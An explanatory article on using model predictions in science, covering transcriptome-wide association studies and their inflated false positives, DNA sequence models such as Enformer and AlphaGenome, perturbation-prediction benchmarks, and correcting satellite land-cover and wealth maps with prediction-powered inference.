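A *transcriptome-wide association study* (TWAS) tests thousands of genes, one at a time, in two steps:

1. In a reference sample of people with both genotypes and measured expression, fit a model that predicts the gene's expression from variants within about a million DNA letters of it.
2. Use the model to predict the gene's expression in the participants of a GWAS, and test whether the predictions are associated with the trait.

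The model is a weighted sum of the variants a person carries. A gene usually has more nearby variants than the reference sample has people, so ordinary regression cannot estimate the weights. Programs such as PrediXcan instead shrink the weights and set many of them to zero.

Such a model can capture only inherited differences that act through nearby variants. *Functionally oriented analysis of cardiometabolic traits in a trans-ethnic sample* points out that a gene's heritability, the share of variation in its expression that is genetic, therefore limits how well the model can predict. *RatXcan* reports that nearby variants account for an average of 13.5% to 15.5% of the variation in expression in rat brain tissue, and describes a similar distribution for human blood. In data on 876 Scottish people, *Using regulatory variants to detect gene–gene interactions identifies networks of genes*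 found that only 28% of the 5,033 gene probes with a statistically significant model had an R-squared of at least 0.1.

For a typical gene, then, the prediction misses more than 80% of the variation in expression between people. That makes it too inaccurate for finding a particular person's expression, but a TWAS estimates the relation between only the *genetic part* of expression and the trait. Leaving out the rest also means that the disease can't have caused the predicted difference, because a disease can change a gene's expression but not the DNA a person was born with.

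### How errors in the first step produce false positives

The second step treats predicted expression as exact, although its weights are estimates from a small sample. The consequences are worked out by de Leeuw, Werme and colleagues (2023), in *On the interpretation of transcriptome-wide association studies*. Write G for the genetic part of expression, Ĝ for its prediction and D for the error, Ĝ − G. A TWAS tests the covariance between Ĝ and the trait, which has two parts:

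Cov(Ĝ, trait) = Cov(G, trait) + Cov(D, trait)

Researchers want to know whether the first part is zero. The second part depends on chance errors in the weights and will almost never be exactly zero if any nearby variant affects the trait, by whatever route.

Suppose a gene has two common, independent variants nearby. Variant A raises expression by 1 unit per copy and has no effect on the trait. Variant B has no effect on expression but raises the trait by 0.1 standard deviations per copy. Expression and the trait have no genetic relationship, but by chance in the reference sample, B gets a weight of 0.2 in the prediction instead of 0. Predicted expression then correlates slightly with the trait because it includes B. In a GWAS of 300,000 people, that correlation would be about 7.6 standard errors from zero, and a larger GWAS would make it more significant.

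De Leeuw and colleagues used real genotypes from UK Biobank to simulate gene expression and traits that were heritable but genetically unrelated to each other. At a threshold of 0.05, the share of false positives was often well above 5%. It rose steeply with the size of the GWAS and the heritability of the trait, and fell only slightly as the reference sample grew within the range of sizes now available. Relative to the threshold, the excess was larger at stricter thresholds, which a TWAS needs because it tests thousands of genes. The excess also grew when the researchers kept only genes with a clear genetic influence on expression, which is standard practice.

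The team then analyzed five real traits with blood expression data from GTEx. They ran each analysis twice, once as an ordinary TWAS and once as a *local genetic correlation* test, which was identical except that it allowed for the uncertainty in the weights.

| Trait | Significant genes, TWAS | Still significant after allowing for uncertain weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 107 | 68 |
| Body mass index | 232 | 134 |
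| Type 2 diabetes | 45 | 27 |
| Educational attainment | 108 | 59 |
| Schizophrenia | 92 | 53 |

On average, 41% of the TWAS associations were no longer supported after the correction. Some of these may still be real, since the correction only widens the margin of error. For body mass index, the median standard error had been 11% too small, enough to turn a p-value that should be 0.0001 into about 0.00001. Some genes had no detectable genetic influence on expression in the reference sample, so their predictions were essentially noise. The TWAS still found about as many associations for these genes as for the others, while the local genetic correlation found almost none.

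### Prediction error or polygenicity?

In *A gene-specific variance-control approach*, Liang, Nyasimi and Im (2026) accept that the inflation is real but attribute it to another cause, *polygenicity*, which means that thousands of variants across the genome each have a small effect on most traits. In their simplest simulation, 1,000 people had 999 independent variants, and each variant had one random effect on expression and another, unrelated one on the trait. The researchers calculated expression with the exact weights, so there was no prediction error, but the test still found too many associations. This happens because two sets of 999 random numbers are almost never perfectly uncorrelated, and a large study will detect the small correlation between them.

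Liang and colleagues also cite the textbook result that noise in an explanatory variable weakens associations but can't create them, provided the noise is unrelated to the outcome. This argument is less convincing because the textbook noise differs at random from person to person, whereas an error in a TWAS weight is the same for everyone who carries the variant. If the variant affects the trait, the error is related to the outcome. Liang and colleagues checked real, noisy weights without polygenicity using traits with no genetic component, for which de Leeuw and colleagues' theory also predicts no inflation.

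The two teams also define a false positive differently. De Leeuw and colleagues count an association as false if the genetic parts of expression and trait do not covary. Liang and colleagues count it as false if expression has no effect on the trait, even when the genetic parts overlap by chance. Both problems can occur in the same study, and both get worse as GWAS grow.

Liang and colleagues' remedy starts from the Z score, the estimate divided by its standard error. For genes with no effect on the trait, the average of Z² should be 1, but they found

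average Z² ≈ 1 + N × h² × Φ

where N is the number of people in the GWAS, h² is the heritability of the trait, and Φ is a number that they estimate for each gene by simulation. Its median is about 0.00002. With 300,000 people and a heritability of 0.5, the average is 1 + 3 = 4, so Z scores spread twice as widely as they should. The false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.05 is then 33%. At 7 × 10⁻⁶, the threshold for testing some 7,000 genes, it is about 2.5%, which is 3,500 times too high.

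The correction divides each Z score by the square root of the expected average, here 2. Across 110 traits, it reduced the median number of significant genes from 12 to 4. Psychiatric disorders, which are highly polygenic, lost a larger share of their significant genes than immune traits did. After the correction, only effects well above the polygenic background remain detectable. The correction also leaves two older problems unsolved. One variant may regulate several genes, only one of which matters for the disease, and a variant that affects expression may simply be inherited along with another that affects the trait.

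Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is little help here. It would need a sizable sample of people with measurements of both gene expression and the trait, and researchers use TWAS because they lack such a sample.

### Prediction from the DNA sequence

PrediXcan has weights only for variants that occur in its reference sample, so it can't predict the effect of a new or very rare mutation. *Sequence-to-expression models* could in principle predict such effects, because their input is the DNA sequence itself. Enformer, a neural network from 2021, takes in 196,608 letters of DNA and outputs 5,313 *tracks* for human cells. Each track is the predicted result of one kind of experiment in one cell type, such as measuring how much RNA production starts at each position. The tracks have one value for every 128 letters. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva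 and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that takes in a million letters and predicts thousands of tracks, some of them letter by letter.

Such a model can be scored on its accuracy *across genes*, meaning how well it tells active genes from inactive ones, or *across people*, meaning how well it tells who has higher expression of a given gene. When given the DNA of individual people, Enformer was accurate across genes but not across people in two studies, *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) and *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA* (Sasse, Ng and colleagues, 2023).

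| | Huang and colleagues | Sasse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Blood cell lines from 421 people | Brain tissue from 839 people |
| Correlation across genes | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Genes tested across people | 3,259 | 6,825 |
| Average correlation across people | Close to 0 | 0.01 |

Although the average correlations are near zero, some genes have strong correlations, many in the wrong direction. Sasse and colleagues found a significant correlation between predicted and measured expression for 598 genes, but for 195 of these (33%), people with higher predictions had *lower* expression. The correlation was 0.85 for one gene, *DDX11*, and −0.49 for another, *GSTM3*. On the 1,570 genes where the team could compare the two methods, the average correlation was 0.26 for PrediXcan and 0.02 for Enformer. PrediXcan also got the direction right for every gene it predicted significantly. Huang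 and colleagues tested Enformer and three other sequence models. The four agreed more on how strongly a gene's predictions correlated with its measured expression than on the direction, which suggests that they can often identify the variants that affect expression without correctly predicting whether those variants raise or lower it.

A model can score well across genes without predicting any differences between people. Suppose one gene typically produces 10 RNA copies per cell and another 1,000, and people differ from the average by a tenth. A model that predicted each gene's average for everyone would have an almost perfect correlation across genes and none across people. *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction* (Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues, 2026) found that the high scores of these models come largely from recognizing whether genes are on or off.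 Training also limits what Enformer can learn about individual differences. It was trained on the reference genome, a single standard sequence, so its training data included thousands of genes but only one human version of each.

### AlphaGenome and training on personal genomes

AlphaGenome predicts differences in gene activity between people better than Enformer does, although it too learned from reference sequences. In *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, Shen (2025) compared the two on 300 genes in GTEx, counting each gene separately in each tissue. The correlation between predicted and measured activity across people was positive in 72% of the 3,430 cases for AlphaGenome and 45% for Enformer. For one gene, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and 0.82 with AlphaGenome. But AlphaGenome still got the direction wrong in more than a quarter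 of cases, and simpler models trained on individuals' data did better overall.

Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, trained a sequence model on the genomes and measured gene expression of 689 people. For genes in the training data, the model predicted expression in new people about as well as PrediXcan, and it correctly predicted the direction of differences between people for *GSTM3*. It could not predict such differences for genes outside the training data. Training on more genes made it worse at the original ones, whereas a model learning general rules would be expected to improve. The team concluded that it had mainly learned which variants predict each gene's expression, as PrediXcan does.

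Li, Luo and Huang (2026), in *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, found the same divide with several other models. With only 50 people in the training data, their best version reached an average correlation of 0.19 for genes included in training, similar to a PrediXcan-style model. For genes left out of training, the correlation stayed near zero, even with 250 people. The benefit of training on Europeans also shrank when they tested the model on Yoruba people from Nigeria, an example of domain shift. Predictions for the left-out genes improved somewhat when the team added data on which parts of each person's DNA were accessible in the cell, but that requires another laboratory measurement for every person.

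Results were more hopeful for DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that affect gene activity. When Spiro and colleagues trained their model on methylation at 100,000 places in the genome, its predictions of differences between individuals improved at places it had not seen. Models of this kind therefore do not inevitably fail at unseen places.

Researchers already use AlphaGenome to choose and interpret variants. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* tests its predictions for a blood group gene in the laboratory, which can reveal whether the predicted direction of an effect is wrong. *From Germline Variants to Tumor Outcome*, a study of colorectal cancer, uses the predictions as further evidence about genes found by a type of TWAS. AlphaGenome had no colon version of one kind of track, so the researchers pooled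 the tracks for all 546 available cell types and checked that the intestinal tracks showed the same direction of effect.

### The median of 61,150 yeast promoters

Sequence predictions can also help estimate a statistic for a whole population of sequences, if researchers measure some of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues used PPI to estimate the median expression level of 61,150 yeast *promoters*, stretches of DNA next to a gene that control how much RNA it produces. Each promoter had a measured expression level and a neural network's prediction. PPI needed 764 measurements to show that the median is above 5 on the study's scale, while the classical method needed 900. This 15% reduction was the smallest in the team's six applications.

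The choice of the median helps explain why. To test whether the median exceeds 5, PPI labels each measured and predicted value only as above or below 5. A prediction of 4.9 for a true value of 5.1 therefore counts as an error, but a prediction of 9 for a true value of 12 does not. When 5 is near the median, about half the promoters lie on each side of it, so the variance of the measured labels is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the errors in the two directions balance, the variance of the errors equals the share of promoters that the network puts on the wrong side. A saving of 15% implies an error variance of about 0.21, so the network put roughly a fifth of the promoters on the wrong side.

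That does not necessarily mean the predictions were poor. If measured and predicted expression followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.79 would put a fifth of the promoters on the wrong side of the median. Equally good predictions would have saved around 60% of the measurements needed to estimate average expression. The method also gave the predictions full weight. By the later formula for power tuning, about 600 measurements would have been enough for the median. These figures are rough because the label counts used to calculate them are imprecise.

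### Prediction of what happens when a gene changes

Biologists also want to predict how a cell will respond to switching a gene on or off. They can measure this with Perturb-seq, which alters different genes in different cells and then sequences each cell's RNA. But humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make roughly 200 million pairs, far too many to test. Several teams have therefore built *foundation models* of the cell, neural networks that learn from the RNA of millions of cells and that researchers can adapt to particular tasks.

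Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five of these models and two other neural networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, and none did better than very simple rules. The first test used data from an experiment that activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. One simple rule added the effects of activating each gene alone. If activating gene A raises a third gene's expression by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts 1.5 for the pair. Every neural network had a substantially larger error than this rule.

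Adding the effects of single genes can't reveal *interactions*, in which a pair has an effect that the single genes would not lead one to expect. Interactions are the main reason to test pairs, and the experiment contained 5,035 of them among 124,000 possibilities. None of the models was better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change. For most genes, three of the models gave nearly the same prediction whichever genes had been activated, and the predictions of two others varied much less than the measurements. Most predictions are pulled toward the average, and these are an extreme case.

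In a second test, the models predicted the effect of changing a single gene that was not in their training data. None consistently beat the average of the training experiments. The most accurate method was a linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in another cell line. Data from gene changes were apparently more useful than data from many undisturbed cells.

The researchers asked the models' developers to review their code, which makes misuse of the models less likely to explain the result. But they used only four datasets, all from laboratory-grown cell lines, and did not exclude experiments in which the intended change may have failed. Other studies had similar findings. *Systema* reports that simple averages performed about as well as three established models on ten datasets, and *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that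 a simple method outperformed the best neural networks.

The main counterargument is that the results depend on how prediction accuracy is measured. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from April 2026, agrees that many benchmarks favor simple methods but cites three newer ones with measures on which foundation models do better. It concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use. For example, average error over 1,000 genes mostly reflects how well a method predicts ordinary responses, but a company looking for a drug combination cares about the few surprising ones. However, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried several measures, including errors on the genes that changed most, and the simple rule still did best. Such rules have since become a normal part of testing. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation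 response prediction models*, from September 2026, includes simple statistical predictors and linear regression among its baselines.

### Matching the prediction to the question

A geneticist with a GWAS locus and ten nearby genes can reasonably use a TWAS to decide which gene to study first, provided the analysis corrects for inflation. Predicted gene activity can't establish that the gene causes the disease, and it gives little information about how active the gene is in a particular patient.

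Sequence models suit questions about differences between genes, such as which genes are active in liver cells. They can also narrow down a list of mutations for laboratory tests. A doctor who needs to know whether a patient's rare mutation raises or lowers expression should have the effect measured, because even AlphaGenome often gets the direction of differences in expression between people wrong.

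Adding the separately measured effects of two gene changes gives a good first estimate of how a cell responds to both together. Biologists still need experiments to find the pairs whose combined effect differs from that sum.

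## Can satellite maps replace ground surveys of forests and land?

Researchers who map forests can check their predictions more easily than geneticists, who often can't measure the gene activity they predict because they would need tissue from living people. Forest researchers can choose places at random and visit them, or study detailed pictures of them, which gives them the measured sample that prediction-powered inference (PPI) requires. A satellite map can then make a small survey several times as informative, but a map used without such a sample can give the wrong area of forest, or the wrong relation between forest and population, even if it is highly accurate.

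### From images to a map

A satellite such as Landsat records how much sunlight each patch of ground reflects at several wavelengths, including some that people can't see. Most Landsat patches, or *pixels*, are 30 by 30 meters. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so a forest and a bare field give different readings. To make a *land-cover map*, people label some pixels by type, such as forest or cropland. A model learns which readings go with which label, then predicts a label for every other pixel. Some models instead predict a number, such as the percentage of a pixel covered by trees.

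Much of the "ground truth" for these maps comes from people interpreting images rather than from ground surveys. For a study of tree cover in the United States, Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, used 983 high-resolution satellite images to estimate by eye how much of each 30-meter square was under trees. Such reference labels only have to be clearly more accurate than the map, but their errors still matter. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), guidelines for an international committee of space agencies, cites a synthetic example in which a map was 93% accurate. When the locations were uncertain by one pixel, the measured accuracy was 7.6% too low because some comparisons used the wrong patch of ground.

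The guidelines recommend spending at least 30% of a mapping budget on checking the map, and call an unchecked map "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis".

### Why counting pixels gives the wrong area

*Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) shows how to correct an estimate of deforestation made by counting the pixels that a map labels as deforested. Its example is a hypothetical map of 10 million pixels, of which 200,000, or 2%, are labeled as deforested. Analysts check 640 pixels against better images, choosing them at random within each class on the map. The counts below reproduce the published estimate.

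| Label on the map | Pixels on the map | Pixels checked | Really deforested | Estimated deforested pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 200,000 | 75 | 66 | 176,000 |
| Forest gain | 150,000 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable forest | 3,200,000 | 165 | 1 | 19,394 |
| Stable non-forest | 6,450,000 | 325 | 2 | 39,692 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 640 | 69 | 235,086 |

The last column is the *stratified estimator*. For each class on the map, it multiplies the mapped area by the share p of checked pixels that were really deforested, then adds up the results:

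estimated area = sum of (mapped area × p)

With n pixels checked in a class, the standard error is

√( sum of (mapped area)² × p(1 − p)/(n − 1) )

which comes to 34,907 pixels. The 95% interval therefore extends 68,418 pixels to either side of the estimate. In hectares, the corrected area is 21,158 ± 6,158, while counting pixels gives 18,000.

Three checked pixels account for a quarter of this estimate and about 95% of its variance. The map missed the deforestation in all three, and each one represents almost 20,000 others because the stable classes are so large. If the analysts had found two missed pixels instead of three, the estimate would have been almost 20,000 lower. The interval includes the original count of 200,000, so this sample can't establish that the map undercounts deforestation. The analysts could narrow the interval by checking more pixels where the map is likely to have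 missed deforestation, such as along the edges of known clearings.

The map still makes the estimate more precise. If the analysts had ignored it and checked 640 pixels chosen at random from the whole region, the interval would have extended about 117,000 pixels on either side of the estimate. Without a map, they would have needed to check about 1,900 pixels to match the precision of the stratified sample.

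The map's *overall accuracy*, the share of the area with the correct label, was 95%. For rare classes, this figure means little, as with the Florida voters in the category "other". Two other measures are more useful. *User's accuracy* is the share of the area mapped as a class that really belongs to it, here 88% for deforestation. *Producer's accuracy* is the share of the real class that the map shows, here 75%. The correctly mapped area equals the mapped area times the first and the true area times the second, so

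mapped area / true area = producer's accuracy / user's accuracy

In the example this is 0.75/0.88, or 0.85. A pixel count gives the right area only if the two accuracies are equal, so that false detections and missed areas cancel out. Some uses don't require equal accuracies. A ranger responding to illegal logging needs a high user's accuracy to avoid wasted trips, but can tolerate a map that misses some clearings.

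A simulation by Lu and colleagues shows that a map's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it gets area right. They treated a detailed crop map of Iowa as the truth, with maize in 35% of 100,000 places, and added errors to copies of it. When they relabeled 40% of the places as "not maize", the map was still 86% accurate, but it showed maize in only 21% of places, two fifths too little. When they instead gave every place a random label, with a 35% chance of maize, the map was useless for finding maize but still gave the right total.

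### Two tests in the Amazon

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested PPI on forest loss in the Amazon between 2000 and 2015. They used 3,192 parcels of land, each with a satellite-based estimate of forest cover and a reference label of deforested or not deforested. They trained a model on half of the parcels to predict deforestation from the forest-cover estimates. They then tested PPI on the other 1,596, hiding most of the labels as in the galaxy test.

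The naive interval missed the true share of deforested parcels, while PPI gave valid intervals that were narrower than those from labels alone. To reject the hypothesis that there was no deforestation, PPI needed 21 labels and the classical method needed 35. That hypothesis is easy to reject, since a single deforested parcel disproves it, so these figures are more useful for comparing interval widths than for planning a survey. The reduction in labels also depends on the model. PPI needed 40 labels, more than the classical method, when a linear regression replaced the original set of decision trees.

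The true share in this test is the share among the 1,596 parcels, which may differ from the share for the whole rainforest. Lu and colleagues estimated deforestation for the entire Brazilian Amazon over the same years, using 1,386 reference points and a NASA forest-cover map with 4.4 billion pixels. They counted a pixel as deforested if its tree cover had fallen by at least 25 percentage points. Every method gave an estimate between 5% and 6% of the area, including a simple pixel count, which fell inside the corrected intervals.

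The map's producer's accuracy of 69% and user's accuracy of 71% help explain this result. The map missed almost a third of the deforestation, but false detections covered a similar area, so the count should be only about 3% too low. Nobody could have known this without the reference points. A bias that small is also hard to detect with 1,386 points, whereas Angelopoulos and colleagues knew the exact answer for their parcels and could detect a small error.

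Even with a nearly unbiased map, the reference points showed how large the uncertainty was. Combining the points with the map through PPI gave an effective sample size 1.8 times the number of points. The ratio rose to about 2.4 when the researchers used points sampled separately within zones of likely forest change, as in the hypothetical example.

### Four regressions

Environmental scientists and economists often want to know how land cover relates to factors such as roads or rainfall. This requires regression coefficients, which the stratified estimator does not provide. Lu and colleagues ran each of four regressions three ways: with satellite predictions only, with the measured sample only, and with a tuned version of PPI that corrects each coefficient directly.

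| Outcome | Explanatory variables | Variables predicted from satellite data | Measured sample | Places with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation, Brazilian Amazon | Distance to roads, distance to rivers, elevation, slope | Deforestation | 1,386 | 963,548 |
| Tree cover, US | Aridity, elevation, slope | Tree cover | 983 | 983,238 |
| Housing price, US | Income, night-time lights, road length | Lights, road length | 500 | 46,418 |
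| Forest cover, US | Elevation, population | Forest cover, population | 500 | 67,968 |

For the last two, the researchers already had measured values for every location and hid all but 500, so they knew the true coefficients. The predictions came from MOSAIKS, a system that estimates many variables from the same daytime satellite images. The "measured" forest cover also came from a satellite map, made by an established project, so this test shows how well one map can substitute for a better one.

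The map-only estimates ranged from 18.9% too small to 64.3% too large in magnitude. Only one of their intervals contained the true coefficient, while all of the PPI intervals did. The satellite predictions made housing prices seem more strongly related to lights and roads than they are, and made forest cover seem less strongly related to elevation and more strongly related to population.

The exception was the effect of income on housing prices. The researchers had measured income for every location, and they suspect it was unrelated to the errors in the other two variables, which would have left its coefficient almost unbiased. This coefficient also benefited most from PPI, with an effective sample size 16.7 times the measured sample. The factor was only 1.6 for the road length coefficient in the same regression, so a map can help much more with one question than with another.

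In the Amazon regression, the map alone indicated more deforestation near rivers, with a very narrow interval. The intervals from the measured sample and from PPI were much wider, and both included zero. The link may still be real, because earlier studies have found more deforestation near navigable rivers and an interval that includes zero is compatible with a small effect. But the map-only estimate fell outside the PPI interval, which is a reason to doubt its size. PPI multiplied the effective sample size for this coefficient by only 1.2, so settling the question would take many more reference points.

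The Amazon results may look slightly too good because the researchers chose the cutoff of 25 percentage points after looking at the same 1,386 reference points they then used to correct the map. This reuse probably had little effect, since they used so many points to choose a single number.

The other limitation is that Lu and colleagues based most of their results on one measured sample per regression, which can't show how often the intervals would contain the true coefficient. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, drew 500 different samples for each of several regressions, including ones with the same US satellite data. Their corrected 90% intervals contained the true coefficient close to 90% of the time, or slightly more. The naive estimates were sometimes wrong by a third or more, and often too far from zero.

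Kluger and colleagues also tested clustered samples, which are common in fieldwork because measuring many plots in a few areas saves travel. Neighboring plots resemble each other, so a standard formula gives intervals that are too narrow. The researchers instead estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing whole clusters rather than single plots, and the coverage was again close to 90%.

### How a map with an R-squared of 0.92 can double an effect

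Lu and colleagues then added errors to the forest data to see which kinds matter. They created artificial maps from the measured values for all 67,968 places, where the true coefficients were 1.4 for population and −12 for elevation.

They first added random noise (classical error). As expected, noise in forest cover did not bias the coefficients, but noise in population shrank the population coefficient, to roughly half its true size when the population map's R-squared was 0.68. Noise in population also made the elevation coefficient too large, although the elevation data were perfect.

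Next they simulated *saturation*, in which predictions level off at high values. A satellite image of a dense forest, for example, may change little as the forest gets denser. They applied a square-root curve to the maps, which compresses the differences between high values. The resulting population map had an R-squared of 0.92, but using it nearly doubled the population coefficient. Because the map compressed differences in population, the same differences in forest cover seemed to go with smaller differences in population, which made the slope steeper. Even when they curved both maps so slightly that the R-squared was still 0.997, the interval for this coefficient did not include the true value.

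The third kind of damage was the familiar pull toward the average. If every value moves 20% of the way there, the effects on the coefficients follow from algebra:

| Map pulled toward its average | Population coefficient (truth: 1.4) | Elevation coefficient (truth: −12) |
|---|---|---|
| Population only | 1.75 | −12 |
| Forest cover only | 1.12 | −9.6 |
| Both | 1.4 | −9.6 |

When both maps are damaged, the two errors cancel out in the population coefficient but not in the elevation coefficient. A researcher who checked only the population coefficient would wrongly conclude that the maps were safe to use.

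PPI corrected all three kinds of damage, but its gain in precision depended on how much information remained in the maps. The effective sample size for the elevation coefficient was 21.6 times the measured sample with a little noise in both maps, but only 1.9 times with heavy noise. Strongly curved maps still gave a factor of 20, because a curve preserves the order of the values and loses little information. The 500 measured places alone were too few to show any relation between forest and population, but adding a reasonably good map revealed it without biasing the estimate.

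### Corrections that rely on assumptions

Researchers had other ways to correct satellite data before PPI. Alix-Garcia and Millimet (2023) studied whether a conservation program in Mexico reduced deforestation, and they modeled the map's mistakes. To see why this helps, suppose a map labels 5% of intact land as deforested and misses 25% of real deforestation. If the true rates are 10% outside the program and 6% inside, the mapped rates are

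outside: 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 75% = 12.0%

inside: 0.94 × 5% + 0.06 × 75% = 9.2%

The program appears to prevent 2.8 percentage points of forest loss instead of 4. The map falsely detects clearing in 5% of intact forest and misses 25% of real clearings, which shrinks the effect by a factor of 1 − 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.70, so dividing by 0.70 recovers the true effect. But if clouds hide more of the clearings inside the program area, and the map misses half of them, the mapped loss rate there is 7.7% and the program appears to prevent 4.3 points. Dividing by 0.70 would then make the estimate worse. Alix-Garcia and Millimet let the error rates vary with environmental conditions, but their correction works only if they have chosen the right formula for that variation. According to Lu and colleagues, the correction also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes.

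Proctor and colleagues (2023) used *multiple imputation*. They fitted a statistical model of how measured and satellite values relate in places that had both. They then used the model to fill in plausible true values everywhere else several times, with different random draws, ran the regression on each completed dataset and combined the results. The spread of the results across datasets represents the uncertainty due to prediction errors. This method handles errors in both outcomes and explanatory variables, but it depends on the statistical model being right. Kluger and colleagues report that in some of Proctor and colleagues' own experiments, the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 80% of the time.

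Gordon and colleagues (2023) tried to build a map without the errors that cause bias. They studied how roads relate to forest cover in West Africa, where the errors in the forest map were correlated with distance from roads. They used *adversarial training*, in which a second model is trained to predict a variable, here the distance to a road, from the first model's errors, and the first model is trained to make errors that don't allow this prediction. This targets the bias in a study of roads, but a study of rivers or rainfall might need another map. Lu and colleagues add that the method does not provide confidence intervals.

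These criticisms come from the developers of a competing method, and the older approaches have an advantage when their assumptions hold. For example, a model of misclassification can in principle work without a random measured sample, while PPI needs one. For land cover, though, researchers can often create such a sample in a few days by labeling images, so they have little reason to rely on assumptions about the errors. Lu and colleagues recommend that mapmakers publish, with every map, a random set of reference points kept out of all training and tuning.

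### Where to put the test points

Many developers have no random sample and instead test their map on labeled points they held back from training. Tyukavina and colleagues do not accept this as a check of the map's accuracy. The held-back labels tend to contain the same mistakes as the training labels, so the map will probably look more accurate than it is.

Testing a model close to its training plots can also overstate its accuracy elsewhere. Suppose foresters measure ten plots around each of 50 villages, and a developer randomly holds back a tenth of the plots for testing. Almost every test plot then has training plots within walking distance, with similar soil, rainfall and history. A model that has learned only what the forest around each village is like will do well on this test but could fail in the large areas between villages.

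In 2020, Ploton and colleagues used an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a model to predict forest biomass, the weight of the living trees. With randomly chosen test points, the model seemed to explain more than half of the variation in biomass, but it explained almost none under *spatial cross-validation*, which keeps test points away from training points.

Wadoux and colleagues argued in 2021 that spatial cross-validation is too pessimistic. Map users want to know the average error over the whole mapped area, including places close to training plots, where predictions are better. Spatial cross-validation excludes those places from the test, so it exaggerates the error. In their simulation of biomass mapping, ordinary random cross-validation came closer to the true error, although it too performed poorly when the plots were strongly clustered.

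The better test depends on where the predictions will be used. Random test points are a fair check for a region with plots spread evenly throughout. The spatial test is closer to what users will experience in a country with no plots, and there Ploton and colleagues' result is a strong warning. Testing on a random sample of the mapped area avoids having to choose between the two tests, because the sample includes places near to and far from the training plots in the right proportions, however much neighboring places resemble each other. Wadoux and colleagues recommend such a sample, as do Tyukavina and colleagues in their guidelines.

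Checking a biomass map against randomly chosen plots is expensive. An analyst can recognize a clearing in an image, but to estimate biomass, foresters have to measure tree trunks on site or use laser scans calibrated against such measurements. Some plots will be dangerous or too expensive to reach. Olofsson and colleagues note that places nobody can check have no chance of entering the sample, and they advise researchers to report how much of the area this affects. Satellite maps can therefore replace many field visits in studies of land cover, but far fewer in studies of biomass.

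### When maps disagree

Several maps often exist for the same place, and they may differ substantially. Venter and colleagues (2022), cited by Lu and colleagues, compared three global land-cover maps and found that one showed more shrubland than the others and another showed more grassland. Alix-Garcia and Millimet found significant differences between two widely used forest maps of Mexico. Bastin and colleagues (2017) had people label high-resolution images of the world's drylands and estimated 40% to 47% more forest than earlier satellite maps had shown.

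Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Dryland trees often stand far apart, so whether a place counts as forest depends on how much tree cover the definition requires. If two maps use the same definition and still differ, at least one is wrong, but comparing them doesn't show which. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend checking all the maps against one random set of reference points, using shared definitions and sampling more heavily where the maps disagree. They also warn against relying on a global accuracy figure for a single country, because accuracy varies by place. A map that is 80% accurate worldwide could be much less accurate in a cloudy region with small fields.

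Foundation models are making it easier to produce new maps. AlphaEarth Foundations, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, condenses a year of observations of each 10-by-10-meter square of land into 64 numbers, called an *embedding*. Researchers can train a simple classifier on these numbers with relatively few labeled places, instead of processing the images themselves, which leaves more labels for checking the map. They still need to check it, because pixel counts from a map based on embeddings can be as biased as those from any other map. Agreement between maps may also become weaker evidence that they are correct. If two teams use the same embeddings and neither can distinguish an oil palm plantation from natural forest, their maps will agree on the wrong label.

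## Can satellite estimates of wealth show whether aid works?

Measuring a family's wealth requires a visit, so checking a wealth map costs far more than checking a land-cover map. Researchers have therefore looked for corrections that need no new measurements. These corrections can recover effects that a map underestimates, but they fail if an aid program changes how villages look without changing their wealth.

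### From household surveys to wealth maps

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) are the main source of training data for these maps in Africa. In each sampled village or neighborhood, interviewers visit 20 to 30 households and record what each one owns. Researchers convert the answers into an index from 0 to 100 and average it over the households. A neural network learns to predict this average from a satellite image of the surrounding area, using only signs of wealth visible in the image. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) identifies urban build-up as a key predictor.

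Once trained, the network can estimate wealth for villages that no interviewer has visited, and for past years with usable images. This appeals to people who evaluate aid, because surveys rarely cover enough of the villages that a program reached. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, also write that the surveys cost millions of dollars and that new ones are unlikely after funding cuts at USAID, the US aid agency that coordinated them.

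### Electricity in Uganda

Nearly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa had no grid electricity in 2018, including about 24 million in Uganda (Stanford News, *With electricity comes prosperity, right?*, 2022). To find out whether a connection makes villages wealthier, *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues, 2021) estimated local wealth from satellite images while Uganda was extending its grid, then compared areas the grid had reached with areas it had not.

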